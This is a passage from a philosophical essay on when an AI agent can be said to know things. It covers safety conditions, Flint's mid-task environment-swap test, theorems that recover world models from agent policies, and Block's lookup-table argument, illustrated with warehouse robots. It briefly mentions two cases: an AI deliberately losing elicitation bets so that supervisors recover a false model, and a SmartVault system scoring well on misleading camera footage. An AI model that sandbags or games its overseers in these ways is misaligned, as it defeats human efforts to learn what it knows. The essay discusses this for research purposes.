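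Piller disagrees that Temp's belief runs in the wrong direction. The display in effect works as a thermostat, and the room's temperature changes at once to match it. If Temp knew this, he could learn the temperature from the same display. On this view, Temp's only problem is that he misunderstands his situation.

Hawthorne objects to the ability requirement. Suppose the display shows three degrees, and Temp works out that this is the cube root of 27. He has now used some mathematical skill of his own, yet it would be absurd to say he knows that the temperature is the cube root of 27 degrees but not that it is three.

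These objections show how hard it is to say what Temp lacks, but they don't show that he knows the temperature. An action-based definition can exclude him without mentioning ability, because it requires a system's success to depend on the fact. If Temp puts on a coat when the display shows three degrees, the coat is useful because the helper has cooled the room to match the display, so the temperature has no influence on what he does.

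The right direction may not be enough either. In another of Pritchard's examples, Alvin has a brain lesion that causes him to believe he has a brain lesion, so anyone who gets the belief in this way is right. Pritchard thinks Alvin clearly doesn't know about his lesion, since his belief is true despite his cognitive abilities and not because of them. An action-based definition has more trouble with this case. If the belief sends Alvin to a doctor, he does the right thing because of the lesion and would have stayed at home without it, so the definition seems to count his belief as knowledge.

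### Hardwired arithmetic

Safety has a different problem with necessary truths, which hold in every possible situation. Suppose someone builds a machine that answers "56" to the question "What is 7 times 8?". This answer could not have been wrong, so it is safe even if the builder picked the number at random. Moses's definition is even more permissive, since it implies that every processor, even a lamp switch, knows everything that is true in all possible runs.

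Pritchard replies with the case of Mathema, who uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13 and gets 156. She doesn't know that the calculator is broken and gives random answers. Her belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could not have been false, but the calculator could easily have given her a different answer, and she would then have believed something false. Pritchard therefore asks whether her method could easily have led her to *any* false belief in response to the same question, which it could.

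Requiring that the action could not easily have failed excludes a random calculator but not one that is stuck on 156. Whenever Mathema asked the stuck calculator for 12 times 13, it would give her the right answer. To exclude it, we have to consider its answers to other questions, such as 12 times 14. Williamson's version of safety allows this because it also covers similar propositions that a person believes on a similar basis. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson develops the idea by treating some statements as "epistemic counterparts" of others, partly to avoid the result that everyone knows every logical truth.

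Facts that happen to be stable raise the same problem. Suppose the guesser opens door 3 in the fixed robot's warehouse. If we consider only nearby situations where it opens door 3 again, it always succeeds, because the parcel is always there. We get the correct success rate, one in eight, only if we also count situations where it picks another door. Counting those situations doesn't rule out the fixed robot, which could not easily have picked any other door.

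The reply also creates a problem, because someone now has to decide which questions are nearby. A machine that always answers "56" fails if we include 7 times 9. A machine that stores all 81 products of the numbers from 1 to 9 passes if we stop there, but fails if we include 12 times 13, for which it has no answer. If we include too many questions, we exclude ordinary knowledge. A child who has learned that 7 times 8 is 56, but always gets 7 times 9 wrong, still seems to know that 7 times 8 is 56. If we include only 7 times 8 so that she counts as knowing it, the machine that always answers "56" passes too.

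If we chose the questions so that the child passes and the machine fails, we would be relying on an earlier judgement about which of them knows the answer, as Williamson expects. We could then no longer use safety to find out what an unfamiliar machine knows.

### Piller's case for sensitivity to distinctions

Piller thinks that safety should have no place in epistemology, because a safe belief is one that the world would continue to fit, whereas people who want the truth want their beliefs to fit the world. Similarly, people who want comfortable shoes want shoes that fit their feet, not feet that fit a particular pair of shoes.

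Piller imagines waking up on his wedding day and seeing on his watch that it is ten to nine. The wedding starts at nine. He badly wants to know the time, so he shouts out of the window to ask a passer-by. But he does not want his belief that it is ten to nine to be true, and he certainly doesn't want it to be ten to nine in nearby situations as well. He concludes that an interest in safety is not an interest in the truth.

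Sosa had anticipated this worry, as Piller acknowledges. He said that we want a conditional to hold, namely that we would have a belief only if it were true. Someone can want this without wanting the belief to be true. This defence seems sound, since the bridegroom can want a watch that shows ten to nine only when it is ten to nine, while hoping that it is still eight o'clock.

Piller's other argument is stronger. He imagines that his brother notices an insult only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever the brother believes that someone has insulted him, he is right, so these beliefs are safe. But he misses all subtler insults. This doesn't make his beliefs less safe, because safety concerns only situations in which he believes that someone has insulted him.

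A cautious version of the table robot, which opens a door only when the code is in its list, has the same fault. It never opens a wrong door, so its actions are perfectly safe, but it finds only one parcel in ten if all 10,000 codes are equally likely. The original table robot is less safe but finds about twice as many parcels.

Piller proposes treating safety as a feature of people rather than of their beliefs. People are safe from error about some matter when they are sensitive to the distinctions involved. If someone asks Piller for a cold drink, he brings a beer from the fridge, but if the beer were warm, he would bring a cold lemonade instead. He is safe from error here because he can respond correctly in either case.

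Safety is broader than Nozick's sensitivity condition, and Piller describes more than one version of it. One version requires that the person get the facts right in every nearby situation, whatever those facts are. Piller can therefore say that people are safe from error in believing that no demon is deceiving them, because there is no demon in any nearby situation, even though they could not detect one. The fixed robot does equally well by this standard in a stable warehouse, since it finds the parcel in every nearby situation, even though it cannot tell one door from another.

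Piller prefers a version based on ability, which requires that a person be able to distinguish the relevant possibilities in conditions normal for using that ability. The fixed robot fails this version because it would open door 3 wherever the parcel was. But we can see this only by considering parcels behind other doors, and the robot's own warehouse has none there.

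## Success across counterfactual environments

A third way to repair the action-based definition is to credit a system with knowledge only if it succeeds across a range of counterfactual environments, which are surroundings that differ from its usual ones. For example, a tester can change the loading rule so that parcels arrive behind another door, or move the fixed robot to a warehouse with a different rule, and see what it does. Safety also covers a range of situations, but only ones that could easily have arisen. A tester can include others, so a fixed reflex that is safe only because its warehouse is stable can fail this test.

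### Moving an agent in mid-task

Flint described such a test in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. The tester lets an agent work in one environment for a while, then suddenly "kidnaps" it and puts it in a different one. The tester compares how well the agent does there with how well it would have done if it had started there, and repeats this for many environments similar to the first. The more the move harms the agent's performance, the more the agent had learned about the first environment. If S(*e*) is the agent's chance of success when it starts in environment *e*, and S′(*e*) is its chance when it is moved there mid-task, its loss is S(*e*) − S′(*e*), averaged over the environments.

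Flint applied the test to his go-karts. Just as the go-kart that plans its turns enters a right-hand bend, someone swaps the bend for a left-hand one. The go-kart needs a few observations to detect the change, and by then it has already started to turn right, so it takes the bend worse than if the bend had been left-handed from the start. The go-kart that corrects its course only after hitting a wall would behave the same way in the left-hand bend with or without the swap, so the swap doesn't make it drive any worse. Adding a data recorder makes no difference, because the go-kart doesn't use the recordings to drive.

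A small loss doesn't show good driving, since the go-kart that hits walls also has a small loss and takes every bend badly. An engineer could not defeat the test by building a go-kart for courses that change shape. If the go-kart relies on any model that takes time to build, the tester can wait until it has built the model and then change the course again.

The test also gives a score for each of the four warehouse robots. Suppose the code is 4,571, the table robot has it in its list, and all four robots have chosen door 3 but not yet opened it. The tester now moves them to a warehouse where the parcel is behind one of the other seven doors and the code matches that door. All 8,750 such codes are equally likely. Because the robots have already chosen, they all open door 3 and find nothing.

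| Robot | Chance of success if it starts there | Chance of success after the move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing robot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Table robot | 0.2125 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Guesser | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Fixed robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test wrongly counts the guesser's lucky commitment as a small amount of knowledge. The guesser has no information about the parcel, but it still loses something by the move, because it had a one in eight chance of finding the new parcel until it committed to door 3.

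One solution is to choose the new warehouse at random from all eight kinds, including the kind with a parcel behind door 3. A robot that has settled on door 3 then succeeds one time in eight after the move. The guesser would have done equally well anyway, so its loss is zero, as is the fixed robot's. The computing robot loses 0.875 and the table robot 0.0875. But a computing robot that misread the code today and settled on door 5 would also lose 0.875, much like the tracker locked onto the wrong patch of sky, so the test still needs Flint's requirement that the action be effective.

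The result also depends on when the comparison starts, just as the outcome of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on when the imagined change happens. If the fixed robot got its setting by trying every door in its first week, it loses nothing by a move when the comparison starts this morning, but a great deal when it starts on the robot's first day.

### Why knowledge seems to make agents both fragile and robust

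By Flint's measure, an agent that gains knowledge becomes worse at coping with a sudden change. A commenter on his essay proposed a definition that seems to imply the opposite, that knowledge lets an agent succeed in a wider range of conditions. Suppose a helmsman steers by a map of the coastline and would steer differently if the map were different. By the commenter's definition, he is using the map's knowledge of the coastline if steering by the map gets him to a certain village on time in many more possible conditions than he could manage without it. Seeing the coastline for himself must also help him little while he has the map, but a lot if he doesn't.

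The two accounts differ in what the agent may do after the change. The helmsman can read a map of the coast he is sailing along. If someone moved him to another coast in the middle of a turn, he might well run aground using his old map. Similarly, the computing robot finds the parcel in every warehouse if the tester moves it before it reads the code, but if the tester moves it after it has chosen a door, it fails wherever the parcel is behind a different door.

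So there is no conflict. Loss, as Flint defines it, is how much better an agent does when it can observe the new environment from the start than when it arrives too late to adapt. An agent can lose a lot only if it does well in the first case. The computing robot's rule lets it cope with many warehouses, but once it has used the rule to make a choice, that choice suits only one of them.

### Adapting to changes that the agent knows about

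Several mathematical results concern agents that can take a change into account before they act, as Kenton and colleagues' mouse does once it learns that the ice is more slippery. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that adapts well to enough such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes.

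In this setting, an agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis. The decision affects how well the agent does, but not the variables that its success depends on. A tester may change any variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it at one value, shifting it by a constant amount or swapping "yes" and "no". The tester may also choose at random among several such changes, with known probabilities. The agent knows what the tester has done, but it can't practise in the altered environment.

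If the agent makes the best possible decision after every change of this kind, its decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect its success. The only exceptions are in environments whose probabilities happen to balance exactly. If its regret never exceeds a small amount, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

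Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. A simplified version shows how their proof works. Suppose 80 per cent of patients would normally have a certain disease, and the doctor must say whether each patient has it. On the new ward, a drug has cured a known share *q* of all patients at random, so the share who have the disease is 0.8 × (1 − *q*). A doctor who wants to be right as often as possible will say "yes" until *q* passes 0.375, when this share falls below a half. Someone who knew only the value of *q* at which the doctor's answer switched could work out the original figure, since 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Richens and Everitt recover the rest of the causal model by finding many such switching points.

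Statistics about which things occur together would not be enough for a doctor to treat patients successfully when circumstances change. Suppose patients with a disease usually have a high level of some substance in their blood. The disease may raise the level, or the high level may cause the disease, and the same statistics would fit both explanations. If a drug lowers the level, patients are still ill in the first case but may not be in the second. A doctor who copes with this change must know which case it is.

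Telling the agent what has changed makes its task easier, and this makes the theorem stronger. The theorem also covers an agent that can cope without this information, since that agent could ignore it. The demanding assumption is that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

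### Achieving many different goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment the same and changed the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions don't change over time. A world model here is an estimate of each transition probability *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

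A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. Going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher has a depth of two. The agent's failure rate *d* measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent's failure rate is at most *d* for all goals of depth up to *n*, its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability with an error of at most

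√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))).

For *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105 when *n* is 51, and √(0.5/450) ≈ 0.033 when *n* is 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which does only a tenth as well as possible, determines this probability to within 0.1 at a depth of 501. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For *P* = 0.01, *d* = 0.1 and *n* = 51, it is about 0.021, which is larger than *P*, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

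The proof relies on either-or questions. Suppose an agent is pushing a heavy door that opens with probability 0.6 at each push. A tester gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- press a red button, then push the door 25 times and have it open at most *k* times
- press a blue button, then push the door 25 times and have it open more than *k* times

The first button it presses shows which outcome its policy favours. The chance that the door opens at most 14 times is about 0.41, and the chance that it opens at most 15 times is about 0.58. The best policy is therefore to press blue when *k* is 14 or less and red when it is 15 or more. By asking about each *k* in turn, the tester finds that the switch comes at 15 and estimates the probability as 15/25 = 0.6. The tester doesn't have to see the agent push the door even once. (The goal has a depth of 51, with one sub-goal for the button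 and two for each push.)

An imperfect agent may press the wrong button, but only when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. With a failure rate of 0.1, it may choose the less likely outcome only if that outcome is at least 0.9 times as likely as the other. When *k* is 14 or 15, the less likely outcome is about 0.7 times as likely, so this agent must also switch at 15. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could switch at 14, 15 or 16, and the tester's estimate would be between 0.56 and 0.64.

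Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this method on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. But for agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 when the maximum goal depth was 10, and it fell to 0.031 when the maximum was 200. For agents trained on only 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15. These agents chose their actions with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the questions can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents without an explicit model acquire one.

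When *n* is 1, the bound is infinite, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could improve on it. An agent whose goals all concern the next step needs to know only which action is best for each goal, not how likely that action is to succeed. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good, whatever the probabilities were. An observer therefore can't infer any of the probabilities from the agent's choices.

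The warehouse robots are agents of this kind, since each opens one door and then stops. Suppose the parcel were behind the door that matches the code only 60 per cent of the time, and behind one of the other doors the rest of the time. The computing robot's policy would still be best. So although the robot actually succeeds with every code, we can infer from its choices at most that no other door is more likely to be right.

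The two theorems also differ in how much an agent must have learned. An agent with many goals but a single environment needs to predict the disease and the blood reading after each of its actions, which it can do without knowing which of them affects the other. Only an agent that must cope with changes to the environment itself needs to know that. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

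### Agents that act at random or see only part of their world

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed this assumption in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but the failure rate must then be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between the red and blue buttons would do at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower. For *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 501, the error is at most about 0.046, compared with 0.033 for an agent that doesn't act at random.

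A failure rate of this kind has to hold for every goal in the test. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that act at random and do well only on average, which is closer to the agents in the experiment. The proof treats each either-or question as a bet. Suppose the agent's regret is 0.05, as a share of the best possible result. If the two outcomes have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent can bet on the less likely one at most about 6 per cent of the time. If the chances are 0.55 and 0.45, it can do so about 28 per cent of the time, because that choice lowers its expected result only slightly. Most of the evidence about what the agent has learned therefore comes from questions where one outcome is much more likely than the other.

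Both also considered agents that can't see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes proved that the same bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, but explains why this is less impressive than it sounds. After pressing the first button, the agent can move at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right place and make all its attempts. Only the first choice depends on the probability. The goals also refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without any information about the hidden states.

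Nayebi shows that, under partial observation, an agent with low enough regret can't treat two histories alike if they lead to clearly different predictions on the questions in the test. For example, a robot that sees the code at the entrance but not next to the doors has to remember something about it, because the view at the doors is the same for every code. Goyal and Yadav also study partial observation in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that a tester can repeatedly return the agent to the start, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe, which need not be a model of the hidden states behind the observations.

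### What "contain" means

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents contain world models, by which they mean that the agent's policy determines the model. Someone who had the policy and knew it was good enough could work out the transition probabilities from it. The researchers call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they explicitly decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

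In this sense, a stored table can contain a world model just as a planner can. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts, the tester can ask 26 either-or questions about each combination, one for every *k* from 0 to 25. A table of 52,000 stored answers would cover them all. If it also had directions for getting from any state to any other, an agent that only looked up its next action could pass every test. Its policy would determine the same transition probabilities as the policy of an agent that worked out each answer.

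The theorems also don't require the list to have come from any experience of the world. A list filled in at random would contain the model too if every entry happened to be right. For the heavy door alone, a random list would have one chance in 2²⁶, or about 67 million, of getting all 26 answers right, so a wide range of tests makes luck a very poor explanation of success.

A fixed reflex can't pass these tests, because it would press the same button for every *k*. Older results were less demanding. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that its regulator could do the same thing in every state and still count as a model.

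*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows how much information even such a policy can carry. The agent has one goal, to get as much reward as possible over time, in an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. An observer who at first regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy is best, gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions this is about 46 bits, which is very little for an environment that takes 1,900 separate numbers to describe.

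The observer gains the same amount of information whichever policy turns out to be best, even if it is a fixed reflex that takes the first action in every state. The observer learns from the fact that this policy is best, and nothing in the agent has to register that fact. Similarly, we can learn where the parcels go from the fixed robot's setting if we already know that the robot succeeds.

This condition is a serious limitation for eliciting latent knowledge. Richens and colleagues hope their method will let people extract a world model from an agent that understands its surroundings better than its supervisors do. But the either-or questions are in effect bets, and Flint worried that an AI system might lose bets on purpose. The supervisors would then recover a false model. Even without deception, the method can miss knowledge, because an agent with a good model may plan badly and fail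 at its goals.

### Choosing the environments

The computing robot has passed every test so far in which it could read the code before choosing a door, but the coding rule was the same in all of them. Suppose the warehouse changes the rule without notice and puts every parcel one door further on, so that the code 4,571 now goes with door 4, and codes with a remainder of 7 go with door 0. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely, the robots perform as follows.

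| Robot | Chance of success under the old rule | Chance of success under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing robot | 1 | 0 |
| Table robot | 0.2125 | 0.1125 |
| Guesser | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fixed robot | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The computing robot now does worst, and the table robot does better only because it guesses when a code isn't in its list. If we instead treat every possible assignment of doors to codes as equally likely, all four robots find the parcel one time in eight, and no other policy that relies on the code could do better. A test that includes every possible environment therefore can't distinguish knowledge from guessing.

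A more flexible robot could read the current rule from a notice. It would cope with any change the notice announced but fail if the notice were out of date. The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem are like this robot with a notice that is always correct. Another robot might work out the new rule from its failures, but only if the rule then stayed the same for long enough. Both robots succeed across a wider range of environments than the computing robot does, but both still depend on something the tester could change.

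We therefore have to say which fact the robot is supposed to know and which environments count. To test whether a robot can tell where today's parcel is, we can vary the parcel's location and the code together while keeping the rule fixed. Testing whether it has learned the rule requires varying the rule early enough for the robot to learn a different one. The computing robot passes the first test and fails the second, unless we count the engineer who programmed it as part of the system. These choices follow from which fact we are asking about, so a tester with no particular fact in mind has no such basis for making them.

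Nayebi makes a similar point about the theorems. An agent that succeeds on a set of tests need only draw the distinctions those tests require. In the SmartVault, overseers could test a system in thousands of altered buildings, but if the camera worked properly in all of them, the system would never have to distinguish a diamond that is really there from footage that shows one. The tests require that distinction only if some of the buildings have misleading footage and the overseers score the system by where the diamond really is. They can do this for tricks they have set up themselves, but for tricks they can't detect, they have only the footage to go by, and a system can succeed by that standard without keeping track of the diamond.

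## Lookup tables and whether the inner process matters

Even a tester who knew what a robot would do in every possible situation, including those no overseer would think of setting up, might not know whether the robot works out its actions or reads them from a list. The table robot discussed so far can be detected because its list covers only one code in ten, but a robot with a complete list would have no gaps to find.

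### A table without gaps

The argument from complete tables has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a policy responds to a finite number of possible observations, someone could write it out as a table that pairs each observation with the policy's action.
2. A machine that follows this table does the same thing as the original system in every situation, whether or not the situation ever arises.
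3. A condition on behaviour alone depends only on what a system does, or would do, in some range of situations.
4. So if the original system meets such a condition, the table meets it too.

A lookup table can also represent a policy that depends on earlier observations, by listing whole sequences of them. If the policy is partly random, the table can give a probability for each action.

In the warehouse, the full table has 10,000 entries, one for each code. A robot that follows it opens the same door as the computing robot every time, so the two robots get the same results in all the earlier tests of sensitivity, safety and success in altered warehouses. The theorems that extract a world model from an agent's choices don't distinguish them either.

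So anyone who thinks that the computing robot knows where the parcel is, but the full-table robot doesn't, needs a condition about more than behaviour. Some of the earlier repairs already include one. Nozick's revised conditions mention the method behind a belief, and whether a rule would have been different if the facts had been different depends on the rule's history. Mentioning the method doesn't distinguish the two robots, though, because "divide the code by 8" and "look the code up" both lead to the right door for all 10,000 codes.

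The two robots may still differ in speed, power use and how they break down. Damage to one table entry spoils the answer for one code, while a fault in the dividing mechanism could spoil the answers for thousands. But a tester who looked for such differences would be using them as clues to the process inside.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, which a slow-witted person has too. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

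Judges are easy to fool, so Block first improved the test. He considered the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. This condition is modal because it also covers conversations that never take place.

He then described a machine that meets it. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and stores in the machine every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine narrows the search to conversations that begin with all three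 lines, and so on.

The machine would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and whose play looks brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

One might object that people, unlike the machine, could keep talking for more than an hour. Block answers that a larger table could cover any chosen length, and that people die eventually. Anyone who replies that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored has started to describe the mechanisms behind human conversation, which Block thinks a definition of intelligence must do.

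He doesn't require those mechanisms to resemble ours. Martians who thought very differently could still be intelligent. He claims only that some processes are too simple, and admits that he can't say exactly what kind of richness they lack.

Block's conclusion extends to knowledge only with the further premise that a complete table fails to know something the original system knows. Critics of such arguments have replied that the tables are impossible, that something else deserves the credit for their success, or that the tables do have the mental quality in question.

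### Tables that outgrow the universe

Nobody could build Block's machine. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, considers conversations of twenty remarks with ten words each, in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words. That makes 200 words, each with 850 possibilities, so a complete table would need

850²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries.

Most of these conversations are nonsense, but Block discusses an estimate for ordinary English that leaves nonsense out. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

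The computer scientist Hector Levesque makes the same point with arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagines a man who can't add, alone in a room with a book. People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he looks up each list in the book and copies out the total. He isn't adding, but the book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A book with only 10²⁰ entries would be useless, because the chance of it containing a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. Levesque concludes that a person who reliably gets these totals right must be adding.

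Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out a lookup table. He grants that Block's machine is conceptually possible but estimates, very generously, that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that covers all conversations containing *b* bits of information needs about 2ᵇ entries, so *b* can be no more than log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 664. English carries roughly five bits per word, so the limit is about 133 words, or 40 seconds of speech at 200 words a minute. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be only about four minutes.

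But a judge hears only a few conversations, and a table containing only those would be small. Shieber therefore needs to show that success in a sample is good evidence of a general capacity. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations and the judge picks *k* of them at random, the chance that it handles more than three quarters of the sample is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

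Shieber refined the estimate to about 37 seconds in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He then reduced it to 27 seconds, because an answer stored in a distant part of the universe could not reach the judge in time. A machine with a radius of one mile that held a terabit in every cubic centimetre could not pass a six-second test.

These calculations are excellent evidence that anything that converses well for several minutes isn't a complete lookup table. But the definition Block attacked still fails, because one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Block also points out that anyone who adds a size limit to the definition has accepted his conclusion, since a limit on storage is a condition on what happens inside the system.

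The reply doesn't apply to small tables. The full warehouse table has 10,000 entries, each needing three bits to specify one of eight doors, so it fits into 30,000 bits, less than four kilobytes. Levesque accepts that simple behaviour is easy to fake in this way. He says that someone who had somehow memorized the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers still wouldn't know how to add.

### From looking up to working out

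Levesque describes another book, as short as a pamphlet, that would teach the man to add. It has a table of the hundred sums of two single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. The man would still be looking things up, but Levesque says that anyone who memorized the book would be adding, even without realizing that the symbols stood for numbers.

The warehouse table can shrink in a similar way. Because 1,000 is a multiple of 8, the first digit of a four-digit code never affects the remainder, so a table of the last three digits needs only 1,000 entries. An even smaller table has a row for each remainder from 0 to 7 and a column for each digit from 0 to 9. For remainder *r* and digit *d*, the entry is (10*r* + *d*) mod 8. A robot with this table starts at remainder 0 and takes the digits of the code one at a time. For 4,571 it gets the remainders 4, 5, 1 and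 3, in that order, and opens door 3.

This robot has only 80 entries and consults them four times for each code. It uses them to do long division, so it is as much a computing robot as the original one. The full-table robot is therefore different because it handles each code as a single item unrelated to any other, not because it has a stored table.

Levesque thinks general competence is what matters. Someone could easily adapt the pamphlet to longer lists of longer numbers, but would have to replace the book of totals with a far bigger one. In the warehouse, the robot with 80 entries can handle the five-digit code 12,345, for which it opens door 1. The full table has no entry for that code, and would need ten times as many entries for each extra digit. So the robots would behave differently on longer codes. But they agree on every code as long as the warehouse uses only four digits, and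 a larger table could extend that agreement to codes of any chosen length.

### Where the table's accuracy came from

Yudkowsky was writing about consciousness and philosophers who imagine a body that talks and acts like a conscious person but is controlled by a giant lookup table with nobody inside. His main reply is that such a large and accurate table is extremely improbable, and that we should look for whatever explains how it came to exist.

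Even for the small warehouse table, the chance of filling in all 10,000 entries correctly at random is (1/8)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹⁰³¹. So if we find an accurate table, we can be confident that something other than chance made it accurate. Perhaps an engineer divided every code by 8 and wrote down the remainders, or copied the entries from delivery records. Yudkowsky compares a table made from a human brain to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person at the other end.

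Yudkowsky also considers a philosopher who insists that someone picked the right table by pure chance. He answers that the improbability now comes from the philosopher, who chose this case out of all the possible ones. But he thinks a table that did arise by chance would not be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. He agrees with Block that behaviour isn't enough.

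How the entries got there does seem to matter for knowledge. As with the smaller table, an action-based definition can say that a full table depends on the coding rule if an engineer copied it from delivery records, but not if someone filled in the same entries by chance. Block thinks a table made by accident would be exactly as unintelligent as a designed one, because its processing would be just as simple. Both verdicts can be right, since the first is about knowledge and the second is about intelligence.

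However, the engineer's table and the computing robot don't differ in origin, because an engineer gave the computing robot its rule too. Block would say that whoever filled in the table had already dealt with code 4,571, whereas the computing robot's programmer may never have thought about it. But the engineer could have let a program divide the codes and fill in the table. Then nobody ever thought about 4,571, and the main difference between the robots is whether the division was done last month or this morning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a similar problem by asking when, if a conscious machine were optimized bit by bit, the consciousness would stop belonging to the machine and belong only to the process that built it.

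### Accepting that the table knows

The simplest response to the argument is to accept that the full-table robot knows where the parcel is. It reads a code that depends on the parcel's position, and it would go to another door if the parcel were there. If the table's entries came from delivery records, their accuracy is not accidental, and the robot meets every requirement of an action-based definition.

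People know many things by rote. A clerk who had memorized all 10,000 codes and their doors, without ever noticing the pattern, would surely know where to find today's parcel. He wouldn't know the rule that connects codes with doors, so he couldn't find the door for a longer code. Likewise, a lookup table that doesn't know the rule may still know where each parcel is, though these two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse.

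Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out a problem for people who think that a giant table could be conscious. A tiny table that handles only a few sentences works exactly as the giant one does, as long as nobody strays from those sentences. So either the tiny table is conscious too, or the giant one is conscious because of entries it never uses, and neither option seems attractive. For knowledge, the second option is much easier to accept, because the unused entries determine what the robot would have done if the parcel had been somewhere else. A robot whose only entry is the one for 4,571 does the same thing this morning as the robot with the full table, but it would have to guess if given almost any other code.

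It is less convincing to say that Block's machine knows things. The warehouse robot's input carries information about the parcel, but a question about the capital of France carries no information about which city that is. If the machine answers "Paris", the fact that Paris is the capital affected its answer only through the programmers. It is also unclear whether the machine gives this answer because it is true, since the programmers would have stored a wrong answer if Aunt Bertha would have given it. Even if a table knows some facts, Block can still say that it doesn't think.

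### Success through competence

Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge requires success to come about through skill. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. Suppose a skilful shot would have hit the target, but one gust blows it off course and a second blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill doesn't explain the hit. Sosa counts an apt belief as knowledge of a basic kind.

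A similar accident could happen in the warehouse. If the computing robot misreads 4,571 as 4,579, it will still open door 3, because the two numbers differ by 8. It divides correctly, but it finds the parcel only because the misreading doesn't change which door it opens. The full-table robot could be lucky in the same way, since its entry for 4,579 is also door 3.

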